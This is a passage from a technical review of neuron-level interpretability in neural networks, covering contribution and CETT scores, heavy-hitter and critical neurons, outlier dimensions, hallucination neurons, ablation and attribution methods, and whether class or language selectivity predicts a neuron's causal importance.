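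| Neuron | Mean activation | Length of output vector | Contribution | Share | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.5 |

Neuron C has zero selectivity and supplies three quarters of the total, while the perfectly selective neuron A supplies the least. Selectivity and dominance are therefore separate, although we can't tell from four invented neurons whether the two properties tend to go together in real models. The shares also depend on the text. C supplies 56 percent on code, where all four neurons are active, and 94 percent on prose.

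### When contributions cancel

Adding up the lengths of neurons' contributions ignores their directions. Suppose two neurons add (10, 0) and (−10, 1) to the residual stream. Each contribution has a length of about 10, but their sum is (0, 1), which has a length of 1. Removing both neurons would therefore change the output by only 1, although their lengths add up to about 20. Removing only the first would change the output by 10, which equals the length of its contribution.

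One way to account for direction is to project each contribution onto the layer's whole output $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{(h_i v_i)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2} .$$

These values add up to 1 across the layer (excluding constant terms), and a neuron that opposes the layer's output has a negative value. In the example, the first neuron scores 0 and the second scores 1. The projection gives the net result but doesn't show that the first neuron cancels most of the second neuron's output.

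The *CETT score* compares lengths instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, define it for neuron $i$ at one token as

$$\text{CETT}_i = \frac{\|h_i v_i\|}{\|y\|} .$$

They describe this score as the fraction of the information flow attributable to the neuron, but the scores do not add up to 1. If 10,000 neurons each add a vector of length 1, and the vectors are all perpendicular, the output has length 100. Each neuron then scores 0.01, and the scores add up to 100. If the four example neurons had perpendicular output vectors, neuron C's results on code would be a CETT score of 0.91, a projection of 0.82 and a 56 percent share of the summed lengths.

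Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *ReLU² Wins*, where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and applies to a group of neurons. They add up all neuron contributions shorter than some threshold and divide the length of that sum by the length of the layer's output. Unlike the single-neuron score, this group score accounts for cancellation between neurons. *HydraLLM* (2026), a method for shrinking models by discarding the lowest-ranked neurons, uses the average single-neuron score to estimate the relative error this causes. The estimate is exact for one discarded neuron, but the combined error from discarding several also depends on the directions of their contributions.

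CETT also doesn't measure how much the layer itself matters. A neuron can supply half the output of a layer that barely changes the residual stream. But Zhang and colleagues found that average contributions grow from layer to layer in Llama 2 7B, so ranking all neurons by the length of their contributions, without dividing by $\|y\|$, would favour the late layers.

### Measuring concentration across a layer

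The *top-k share* is the part of a layer's summed contributions that comes from its $k$ largest contributors. In the example, the top-1 share is 75 percent and the top-2 share is 85 percent. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes every neuron into account by averaging the differences between all pairs:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |c_i-c_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{c}} .$$

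The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 if all $n$ neurons contribute equally and $1-1/n$ if one neuron contributes everything. For contributions of 1, 2, 15 and 2, the differences between the six pairs add up to 42. The numerator of $G$ counts each pair twice, and the denominator is $2n$ times the total contribution, so $G = 84/(2 \times 4 \times 20) = 0.525$. The maximum for four neurons is 0.75.

Very different layers can have the same Gini coefficient. If half of a layer's 100 neurons contribute nothing and the other half contribute equally, the coefficient is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if one neuron supplies 51 percent of the output and the other 99 share the rest equally. The top-1 share is 2 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second, so it makes sense to report both measures.

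Averaging over tokens before measuring concentration can also hide it. If four neurons each respond to a different domain, with equal contributions, one neuron supplies all of the output at any given token. Averaged over the whole collection, each supplies 25 percent and the Gini coefficient is 0. This is the same distinction as between population and lifetime sparseness.

### Heavy hitters

Zhang and colleagues measured the length of every neuron's contribution at each token in Llama 2 7B and found a few large contributions and many small ones in every layer. Dropping the weakest 70 percent at each token gave a group CETT of 0.2 and lowered the average benchmark score by about 1 percent, while dropping 95 percent lowered it by more than 5 percent. The dropped neurons differ from token to token, so these results do not mean that 70 percent of the neurons could be removed permanently.

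Liu and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute a lot across a whole dataset, which they call *heavy hitters*. They ran BERT-base on several language tasks and ranked the neurons in each layer by the overall size of their activations. The distribution again had a long tail. Removing the top 3 percent of each layer, about 90 neurons, reduced accuracy far more than removing the bottom 3 percent. The bottom neurons were chosen because they do almost nothing, so removing random neurons would have been a more demanding comparison.

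Liu and colleagues describe heavy hitters as neurons that have large outputs for any token, while the remaining neurons are active only on particular tokens. If so, the dominant neurons of BERT resemble neuron C. But a high total over a dataset does not show this, because a neuron can reach the same total through moderate activity across the dataset or through a few very large activations.

They also used heavy hitters to compress models. They left the top 25 percent of neurons in BERT-base intact, replaced the weights of the others with a much cruder approximation, and briefly retrained the model. The average score fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 points when they approximated all neurons to reach the same size. For BERT-large, the losses were 1.0 and 5.1 points. In OPT-1.3B, they stored heavy hitters with 8 bits per weight and everything else with 3. This lowered perplexity from 207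 to 81 with simple rounding, but only from 18.5 to 18.3 with a better rounding method. The benefit of protecting heavy hitters therefore depends on how accurately the other weights are approximated.

### Models that collapse without a few units

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the much more extreme claim that zeroing as few as three "critical neurons" destroys a language model's abilities. To look for these units, they first add strong random noise to the vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and rank all units by how much their values change on average. They then zero the top unit, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on that text is at least ten times its original value.

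They applied this to 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and needed between 3 and 45 units for each. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles for five of the models.

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
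| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model whose collapse the paper's summary mentions alongside it. Guessing evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 256,000, so the damaged Gemma is confidently wrong rather than uncertain. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose to about 14 times its original value, and zeroing up to 1,000 units did not raise it 100-fold on the test text.

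Three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after the intervention. In one of them, texts in five languages all led to the same set of three critical units. Intervening on sets found in one version of a model also disabled related versions with different training. The units seem to be redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any three of the four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

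It is unclear what Qin and colleagues count as a neuron. Their percentages imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, but the model's 32 feed-forward blocks have 14,336 hidden units each, or 458,752 in total. Counting every output of every weight matrix in its layers still gives about 1.4 million. For Qwen2.5-72B they give a total of over 1.1 billion, but that model has about 2.4 million feed-forward hidden units.

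Most of the critical units are in "down_proj", the matrix that contains a block's output vectors. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did a similar experiment on LLaVA 1.5 in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*. They count 4,096 units per layer in down_proj, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and 11,008 in the gate matrix, one for each hidden unit. If Qin and colleagues count the same way, a critical "neuron" is usually one coordinate of a block's output. Zeroing it removes one number from the contribution of every neuron in the block, rather than removing a single neuron's whole contribution.

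Qin and colleagues also tested the matrices that compute the hidden units. Zeroing either factor of a gated neuron makes its activation zero, so this test amounts to ordinary neuron ablation. Ablating the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, while ablating ten random units changed it by less than 0.01. A few actual neurons can therefore have a large effect on the model, although ablating these ten did not make it collapse.

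Lu and colleagues ranked the units of LLaVA's gate matrix by the size of their values on 3,000 images. Zeroing the top five, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, was enough to make the model produce only end markers. In InstructBLIP, they had to zero at least 1,200 units, although its language model is from the same family. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but the difference could come from the ranking, because they ranked its units by each value multiplied by its gradient.

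None of these rankings measures contribution as defined above, because none includes the length of the output vector. In the largest models that Qin and colleagues tested, ranking by activation size alone did not find the critical units. Zeroing the top 1,000 units in that ranking raised perplexity only modestly.

### Massive activations, super weights and outlier dimensions

Dominant neurons are easy to confuse with other extreme values found in the residual stream or in single weights. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes massive activations from outlier dimensions. *Massive activations* are values about 1,000 times the average that appear in a few coordinates of the stream, and only at particular tokens such as punctuation marks. *Outlier dimensions* are coordinates with extreme values on most inputs. A *super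 weight* is a single parameter, usually in down_proj, whose removal badly damages the model.

A single neuron could connect super weights, massive activations and outlier dimensions. A super weight in down_proj is one entry of one neuron's output vector. If that entry is 2 and the neuron's activation reaches 500 at some token, the neuron adds 1,000 to one coordinate at that token, which would be a massive activation. If this happened at most tokens, the coordinate would be an outlier dimension. The neuron would also have a very high CETT score, though almost all of its contribution would go to that one coordinate.

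Extreme values might carry information, or they might only keep the other numbers in a range that later layers can use. Before each block, normalization divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. In a vector of 8,192 coordinates, a single value of 1,000 or −1,000 among values of size 1 raises the divisor from 1 to about 11, so the other values shrink about elevenfold. Earlier work also links massive activations to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention when a head has nothing useful to contribute.

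An experiment by Qin and colleagues fits the second explanation well, although they do not interpret it this way. They multiplied the values of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.85 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8, and halving them only to 6.1. If later layers used the sign of these values as information, reversing it should have done at least as much damage as removing the values. Removal would be worse if the model mainly depends on these values having a large magnitude. That would also explain why one of the four units in Llama-3.2-1B can replace the other three.

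Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not just "scale outliers", because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but a model could depend on a large value at any precision. They also report that masking the units changed the normalization values by exactly zero on average in every model tested. Zeroing a unit changes the vectors that later layers normalize, so they may have compared the normalization step's fixed weights instead. Replacing each unit's value with its average, which the next section discusses, would be a more informative test than zeroing it.

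Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a clearer function. Macocco and colleagues ran eight models on 50,000 passages and looked for coordinates whose values were among the most extreme 1 percent on at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these outlier dimensions. In Pythia-12B, zeroing all 36 lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, while zeroing equally many random coordinates changed it by no more than 0.1 points. Without them, the model also predicted a wider range of tokens, 11,116 instead of 7,504. With only the outlier dimensions left, it predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 cases.

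These coordinates therefore favour common words, which is a sensible default when the context gives little guidance. The other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. For the tokens that Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions favour most, those dimensions together affect the score about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates do.

Five of the eight models followed this pattern. OPT-13B did not, although its four outlier dimensions were the most extreme of all, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean. Their effects on the scores of the tokens they seemed to favour nearly cancelled out, so removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

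### Hallucination neurons

Researchers now also use CETT to find neurons associated with a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues used it to look for neurons that predict *hallucinations*, plausible but false answers. They asked each model each general-knowledge question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They recorded every neuron's average CETT score on the words of the answer, and trained a classifier to predict from these scores whether the answer was false. A penalty drove the classifier's weights for nearly all neurons to zero. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons kept a positive weight, and these are the "H-neurons".

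The neurons the classifier uses are not necessarily dominant. A neuron that always supplies 30 percent of its layer's output is useless to the classifier, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent on false answers is useful. In six models, the classifier was right on 70 to 84 percent of new general-knowledge questions, compared with 56 to 68 percent for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It was right on 66 to 76 percent of biomedical questions. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B failed one test, getting only 43 percent right on questions about invented things.

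Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested much larger changes of subject. In each of five models, they trained a separate classifier for each of six areas (general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code) and tested it on all six. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers averaged 0.783 on the area they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others. Some did worse than chance, including one trained on code that scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

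Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But they count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged financial sentiment or an overlooked bug, and the answer formats differ between tests. If a model tends to be wrong when it says "yes" to moral questions, a classifier could succeed there by detecting "yes", then fail on other tests or even predict the reverse of the truth. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. They attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but these two tests are also both multiple choice. Their version of CETT leaves out the division by the layer's output and keeps the sign of the activation, which is arbitrary in a gated neuron.

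Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested only question answering and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers trained on one of three question sets scored between 0.626 and 0.868 on the others. The selected neurons were much less consistent. The classifiers for biomedical and web questions shared no neurons, yet each worked to some extent on the other's questions. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty makes the classifier keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so a different sample of questions can produce a different list of neurons.

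The evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations is weak. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying them generally made models more willing to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. But when Vaddi and Vaddi set their H-neurons to zero in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect in Gemma 3 4B, where zeroing nine H-neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 percent. Removing neurons that cause false answers should have raised accuracy, though Cavus and colleagues take the drop as support for the original causal claim.

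## Causal importance and whether selectivity predicts it

Setting H-neurons to zero is a test of *causal importance*, the change in a model's behaviour, or in its loss (the prediction error that training minimizes), when a researcher alters a neuron. If $b$ is the value that replaces the activation $h_i$, the effect on the loss $L$ is

$$\Delta_i = L(h_i \leftarrow b) - L(h_i) .$$

A neuron's causal importance therefore depends on the inputs, on what $L$ measures and on the choice of $b$, which can reverse a ranking.

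### Choosing the replacement value

*Zero ablation* sets $b$ to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset, and *resampling ablation* takes it from another input chosen at random. *Counterfactual ablation*, also called activation patching, takes it from a matched input that has a different correct answer, such as the same sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one.

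Suppose that neuron C from the earlier example always has an activation of 3. Mean and resampling ablation replace 3 with 3 and change nothing, while zero ablation removes 75 percent of the layer's summed contribution. Both results are correct because C supplies a large constant vector, which later layers may depend on, but no information about the input. The table gives the average squared change in the layer's output for each of the four neurons, assuming that each neuron's activation always equals its mean for the domain.

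| Neuron | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If $\mu$ is a neuron's mean activation and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the columns are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$, each multiplied by the squared length of the output vector. Replacing the activation with its mean changes the output less than replacing it with any other constant. But the smallest change does not always do the least damage, as Morcos and colleagues found when mean ablation hurt convolutional image networks significantly more than zero ablation. A likely reason is that a ReLU unit is often exactly zero but may rarely be near its mean. Neuron A is never at its mean of 2, so on maths, prose and dialogue, mean ablation gives later layers a signal they never normally receive there. Amjad, Liu and Geiger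 (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, saw slightly less damage from mean ablation than from zero ablation in a few small fully connected networks.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, compares zero, mean and resampling ablation with *peak ablation*, which sets a unit to its most common value. Ablating a random half of the units inside OPT-1.3B's attention blocks lowered next-token accuracy from 55.1 percent to 44.5 with peak, 42.4 with mean and 41.8 with zero ablation, but to between 26 and 30 with resampling. Resampling may have lowered accuracy more partly because the sources of its values included random characters and random tokens. Most of these attention units have values centred on zero, so peak, mean and zero ablation use nearly the same number. Feed-forward neurons may not have this symmetry,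 so the choice of method could matter more for them.

Some conclusions hold across ablation methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for zero, mean and counterfactual ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With all three, ablating neurons assigned to the tested domain lowered accuracy more than ablating neurons assigned to another domain. Counterfactual ablation had the largest effect, as expected, because it pushes the model toward a wrong answer instead of just removing information.

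### Estimating the effect from gradients

In its simplest form, attribution is a linear estimate that avoids a separate run for every neuron. If the loss changed at a constant rate as the activation moved from $h_i$ to $b$, the effect would be

$$\Delta_i \approx (b-h_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} .$$

With $b=0$, this is *activation times gradient* with the sign reversed, and it estimates the effect of zero ablation. When $b$ comes from a matched input, it is *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation. One backward pass, the computation used in training to adjust weights, gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

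The estimate fails when the rate is not constant. Suppose a neuron raises the score of the right answer by the amount of its activation, but only up to an activation of 1. At an activation of 3 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, although zero ablation would lower the score by 1. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points between the ablated and original activations. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct effect of 1.

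*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a version that moves the whole input in steps from one text to its matched counterpart. All neurons then change together, so the estimate can still differ from the effect of patching one neuron alone. The paper compares this version with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, the neurons that both methods identified as important made up, on average, only 16% of those identified by either method. Two lists of 100 neurons would overlap this much if they shared 28. Neurons that rank highly by attribution therefore still need to be tested by ablation.

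### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A set of neurons is *necessary* for a task if removing it damages performance, *sufficient* if the model can still do the task with everything else removed, and *specific* if the damage is limited to that task. A set can have one of these properties without the others. If two neurons do the same job, either one is enough without the other, so neither is necessary. Neuron C might be necessary in all four domains, and therefore not specific to any of them.

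Removing any neurons costs a model some capacity, so Li and Subramani measure necessity against a random set of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})} .$$

If accuracy is 80 percent in the intact model, 76 percent without the random set and 40 percent without $S$, the necessity of $S$ is 0.45. The *specificity gap* for a task is the accuracy lost on it by removing that task's own set, minus the average accuracy lost on it by removing other tasks' sets.

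For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest attribution, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. These recurring neurons made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's selection, but removing them hurt most tasks, and hurt a task far more than removing another task's neurons did. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the recurring parts made up 78 to 89 percent of a typical selection, depending on the attribution method. Large parts of the model mattered for nearly every task, and removing a task's own recurring parts hurt it only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, again depending on the method.

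### The dispute over class selectivity

Researchers studying image networks have disagreed about whether selectivity predicts causal importance. Morcos and colleagues zeroed one unit at a time and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they used mutual information instead of class selectivity. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler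 features.

Combining layers can distort the correlation between selectivity and ablation damage, because selectivity generally rises with depth while ablation does more damage in early layers. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them causes damage of 5 and 6. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.8 and 0.9, and ablating them causes damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, ablating the more selective unit does more damage, but the correlation across all four units is negative. This is Simpson's paradox, which Amjad and colleagues used to reinterpret the earlier result.

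One study trained dozens of copies of small fully connected networks on three image datasets. It ranked neurons by mutual information and by selectivity, measured as the largest divergence between a neuron's responses to any one class and its responses overall. It then zeroed neurons cumulatively, starting from the top or the bottom of each ranking. Across a whole network, neither measure predicted importance well, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. Within single layers of ReLU networks, removing the highest-ranked neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the lowest-ranked generally did less.

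Simpson's paradox does not explain the whole disagreement. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and found it negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and absent in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found a weaker relationship in networks that use it. Some of the positive relationship is also rather trivial, since a neuron that is never active has a low score and removing it has no effect. In one layer of 250 neurons, only about 70 were active, and any measure of activity would have distinguished them from the rest. Removing these 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

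The reply's more lasting point is that redundancy can make a neuron look unimportant when it is removed alone. In another layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of 500 neurons to destroy the network's accuracy, although 100 of those 250 were enough to preserve it fully. The same problem occurs in the transformer Llama-3.2-1B, which collapses only when all four of its critical units are removed. Qin and colleagues also found this pattern in the 3-billion-parameter version.

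Selectivity can also miss important neurons. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, and an image belongs to class 1 if exactly one of them is active and to class 2 otherwise. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, so both have zero selectivity, yet removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this by adding a selectivity term to the training loss:

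$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}} ,$$

where $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the channels of each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
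| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Down about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5-fold | Down 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Down about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. These image networks evidently did not need most of the selectivity they normally learn.

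A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several channels, so that no single channel looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of channels with the highest selectivity. Under a stronger penalty, even the best combination became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network, but in those two layers it may partly have spread selectivity across channels instead of removing it.

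It is unclear why networks learn selective units if they do so well without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, or pass through the data. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four main groups of layers, but stayed high in the last group. Penalizing selectivity in the first three groups with $\alpha = -20$ from the start of training reduced final accuracy, but the network did almost as well as one without the penalty if the penalty began after one epoch or later.

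Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from a brief period in which the network needed them. However, their penalty on selectivity was so strong that it might have disturbed the start of training in other ways. With an average selectivity of 0.35, it would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the entire classification loss of a network guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9). When the penalty was weaker ($\alpha=-1$), its starting point made little difference.

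In their ablations, removing the most selective channels from the first three groups of layers did less damage at every stage of training than removing random ones, though the difference was smaller in the early epochs. In the last group, removing the most selective channels did more damage throughout training. This makes sense because the last layers have to separate the classes for the final decision.

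### From selective to important

Inferring that a neuron is important because it is selective requires several premises. Morcos and colleagues' correlations are evidence against the conclusion, but they don't show which premise is false. Other experiments and examples are more informative about that.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A high score reflects a real preference | A unit that responds to ten cat pictures and misses all other cats scores 1 on the class selectivity index |
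| Later layers use the neuron's activity | In trained networks, Ranadive and colleagues found selective channels less important than random ones in most layers |
| No other neurons can replace it | Amjad and colleagues found layers with far more informative neurons than the network needed |
| Unselective neurons contribute less | Two neurons with zero selectivity can determine the class together, and *Selectivity considered harmful* reports accurate networks with very little selectivity |
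| The damage affects overall performance | Removing class-selective units can hurt one class and leave average accuracy almost unchanged |

Ranadive and colleagues' result could mean that later layers don't use the selective channels, or that they use them but also have other channels with the same information. Ablating one group of channels does not distinguish between these explanations.

Measuring importance by overall performance favours unselective neurons, because removing a neuron that is active in only one category can do little damage in the others. If removing a unit made a network misclassify every image in one of 1,000 equally large classes, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Or suppose that removing neuron A raises the loss by 0.4 on code and not at all elsewhere, while removing neuron C raises it by 0.2 in every domain. If code makes up a quarter of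 the data, C is twice as important overall, although A is twice as important for code.

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues measured how removing units affects individual classes. Amjad and colleagues report that when Zhou's group removed the ten units most informative about a given class from one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40 percent on average. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, which helped keep overall accuracy stable. But according to *Selectivity considered harmful*, the class harmed by removing a unit was not always the one that the unit preferred.

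Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, turn the inference from selectivity to causal importance into a prediction that an experiment can refute. If a network needs neurons that are selective for curves, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. Their rival prediction is that if the network represents curves across many neurons, removing the direction for curves, a weighted mixture of neurons, should do more damage than removing any single neuron. The overall correlations from 2018 don't test either prediction.

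### What carries over to transformers

None of the networks in this dispute was a transformer, so their correlations cannot be applied directly to language models. But the objections about redundancy, differences between layers and averaging over categories do not depend on the type of network, and there is evidence of redundancy in language models too. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from a few coordinates of BERT's layer outputs. With 30 coordinates chosen by each of four ranking methods, accuracy was 91 to 95 percent. With random coordinates, it was 81 percent for 30 and 92 percent for 100. Guessing would give 50 percent. These coordinates are not feed-forward neurons, but ranking them clearly does not separate a few informative ones from an uninformative rest.

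Fan and colleagues also tested whether ranking methods agree on which units matter for a grammatical or semantic category. They compared six methods on BERT and two related models. The simplest, Probeless, subtracts a unit's mean activation on other words from its mean on words in the category, so it is a selectivity measure without the usual division. Other methods rank units by the size of their weights in a classifier trained on all units. In BERT, Probeless shared up to 66 percent of its top units with one classifier method and up to 55 percent with another, compared with less than 3 percent for random lists. Those two classifier methods shared up to 64 percent with each other, but most other pairs agreed much less. Another method that uses activations directly shared at most 30 percent with Probeless, and a third classifier method shared at most 29 percent with any other method.

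Fan and colleagues propose this kind of agreement as a sign that a ranking is correct. But all six methods use the same recorded activations, so they can agree on units whose activity correlates with a category even if the model never uses those units. Fan and colleagues did not ablate the units. Li and Subramani's comparison suggests that agreement is no better among methods that do estimate causal effects.

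More direct evidence comes from ablating selective neurons and measuring the effect on what they select for. Ait Hou and Hwa found that GPT-2's accuracy at telling word senses apart, 73 percent on average, fell by 8 points without its sense-selective neurons and by less than 1 point without sense-blind ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar result for Chinese and English in 17 language models. With both languages combined, ablating language-selective neurons hurt the targeted language more than the other in every model. The effect for Chinese alone was also significant in all 17, while the effect for English was less consistent. The paper's lesion tests use activation times gradient, which estimates causal effect, so the neurons may have been chosen partly for that estimate and not for selective activity alone.

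These results support the narrower claim that selective neurons, as a group, matter for their preferred category. They do not show that a neuron with a selectivity of 0.9 matters more than one with 0.6, which would require measuring each neuron's selectivity and ablation effect separately.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School, measures both selectivity and causal impact for ten channels in a convolutional version of CLIP, so this evidence also comes from outside transformers. Each channel responds to a recognizable concept, such as fire, sailboats or Arabic script. Bocini measured selectivity by how well a channel's activation separated images of its concept from other images. To measure causal impact, he zeroed and doubled the channel's activation in separate tests on images of the concept, and averaged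 how far CLIP's final image vector moved relative to the vector's length.

All ten channels had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000. Their causal scores ranged from 0.084 for mushrooms to 0.310 for fashion models, which correspond to moving the image vector by about 9 and 37 percent of its length. The correlation between selectivity and causal score was 0.106. This is very weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because Bocini chose the channels for their high selectivity, so selectivity hardly varies among them. With only ten channels, the data are also compatible with any true correlation from about −0.56 to 0.69.

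The fourfold range is more informative because it shows that units with near-perfect selectivity can differ widely in their causal effect, even on images of the concept they prefer. Bocini did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether a larger effect on the image vector changes how CLIP classifies an image. To find out whether selectivity predicts importance, a study would have to include weakly selective units from the same layer and measure the damage to each unit's preferred category. In a large language model, the effect of a single neuron may also be too small to distinguish from noise.

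## Specialization for a language or a kind of task

Researchers usually test for *specialization* by removing a group of neurons with the same label, because their combined effect is easier to measure than one neuron's. This work is most developed for languages, since text is plentiful, each text has one clear language label, and researchers can test a model's skill in each language separately. If a metric picks out neurons that specialize in French, removing them should damage the model's French but not its Chinese.

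### How often a neuron is active in each language

Most later studies compare their results with *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language and recorded $p_k$, the proportion of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active. They divided these proportions by their sum to get shares $p'_k$, and computed the entropy of the shares:

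$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k .$$

They selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. They counted a neuron as specific to a language only if its activation probability in that language exceeded the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives activation probabilities for four more hypothetical neurons, with entropy in bits.

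| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | French | English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| G | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

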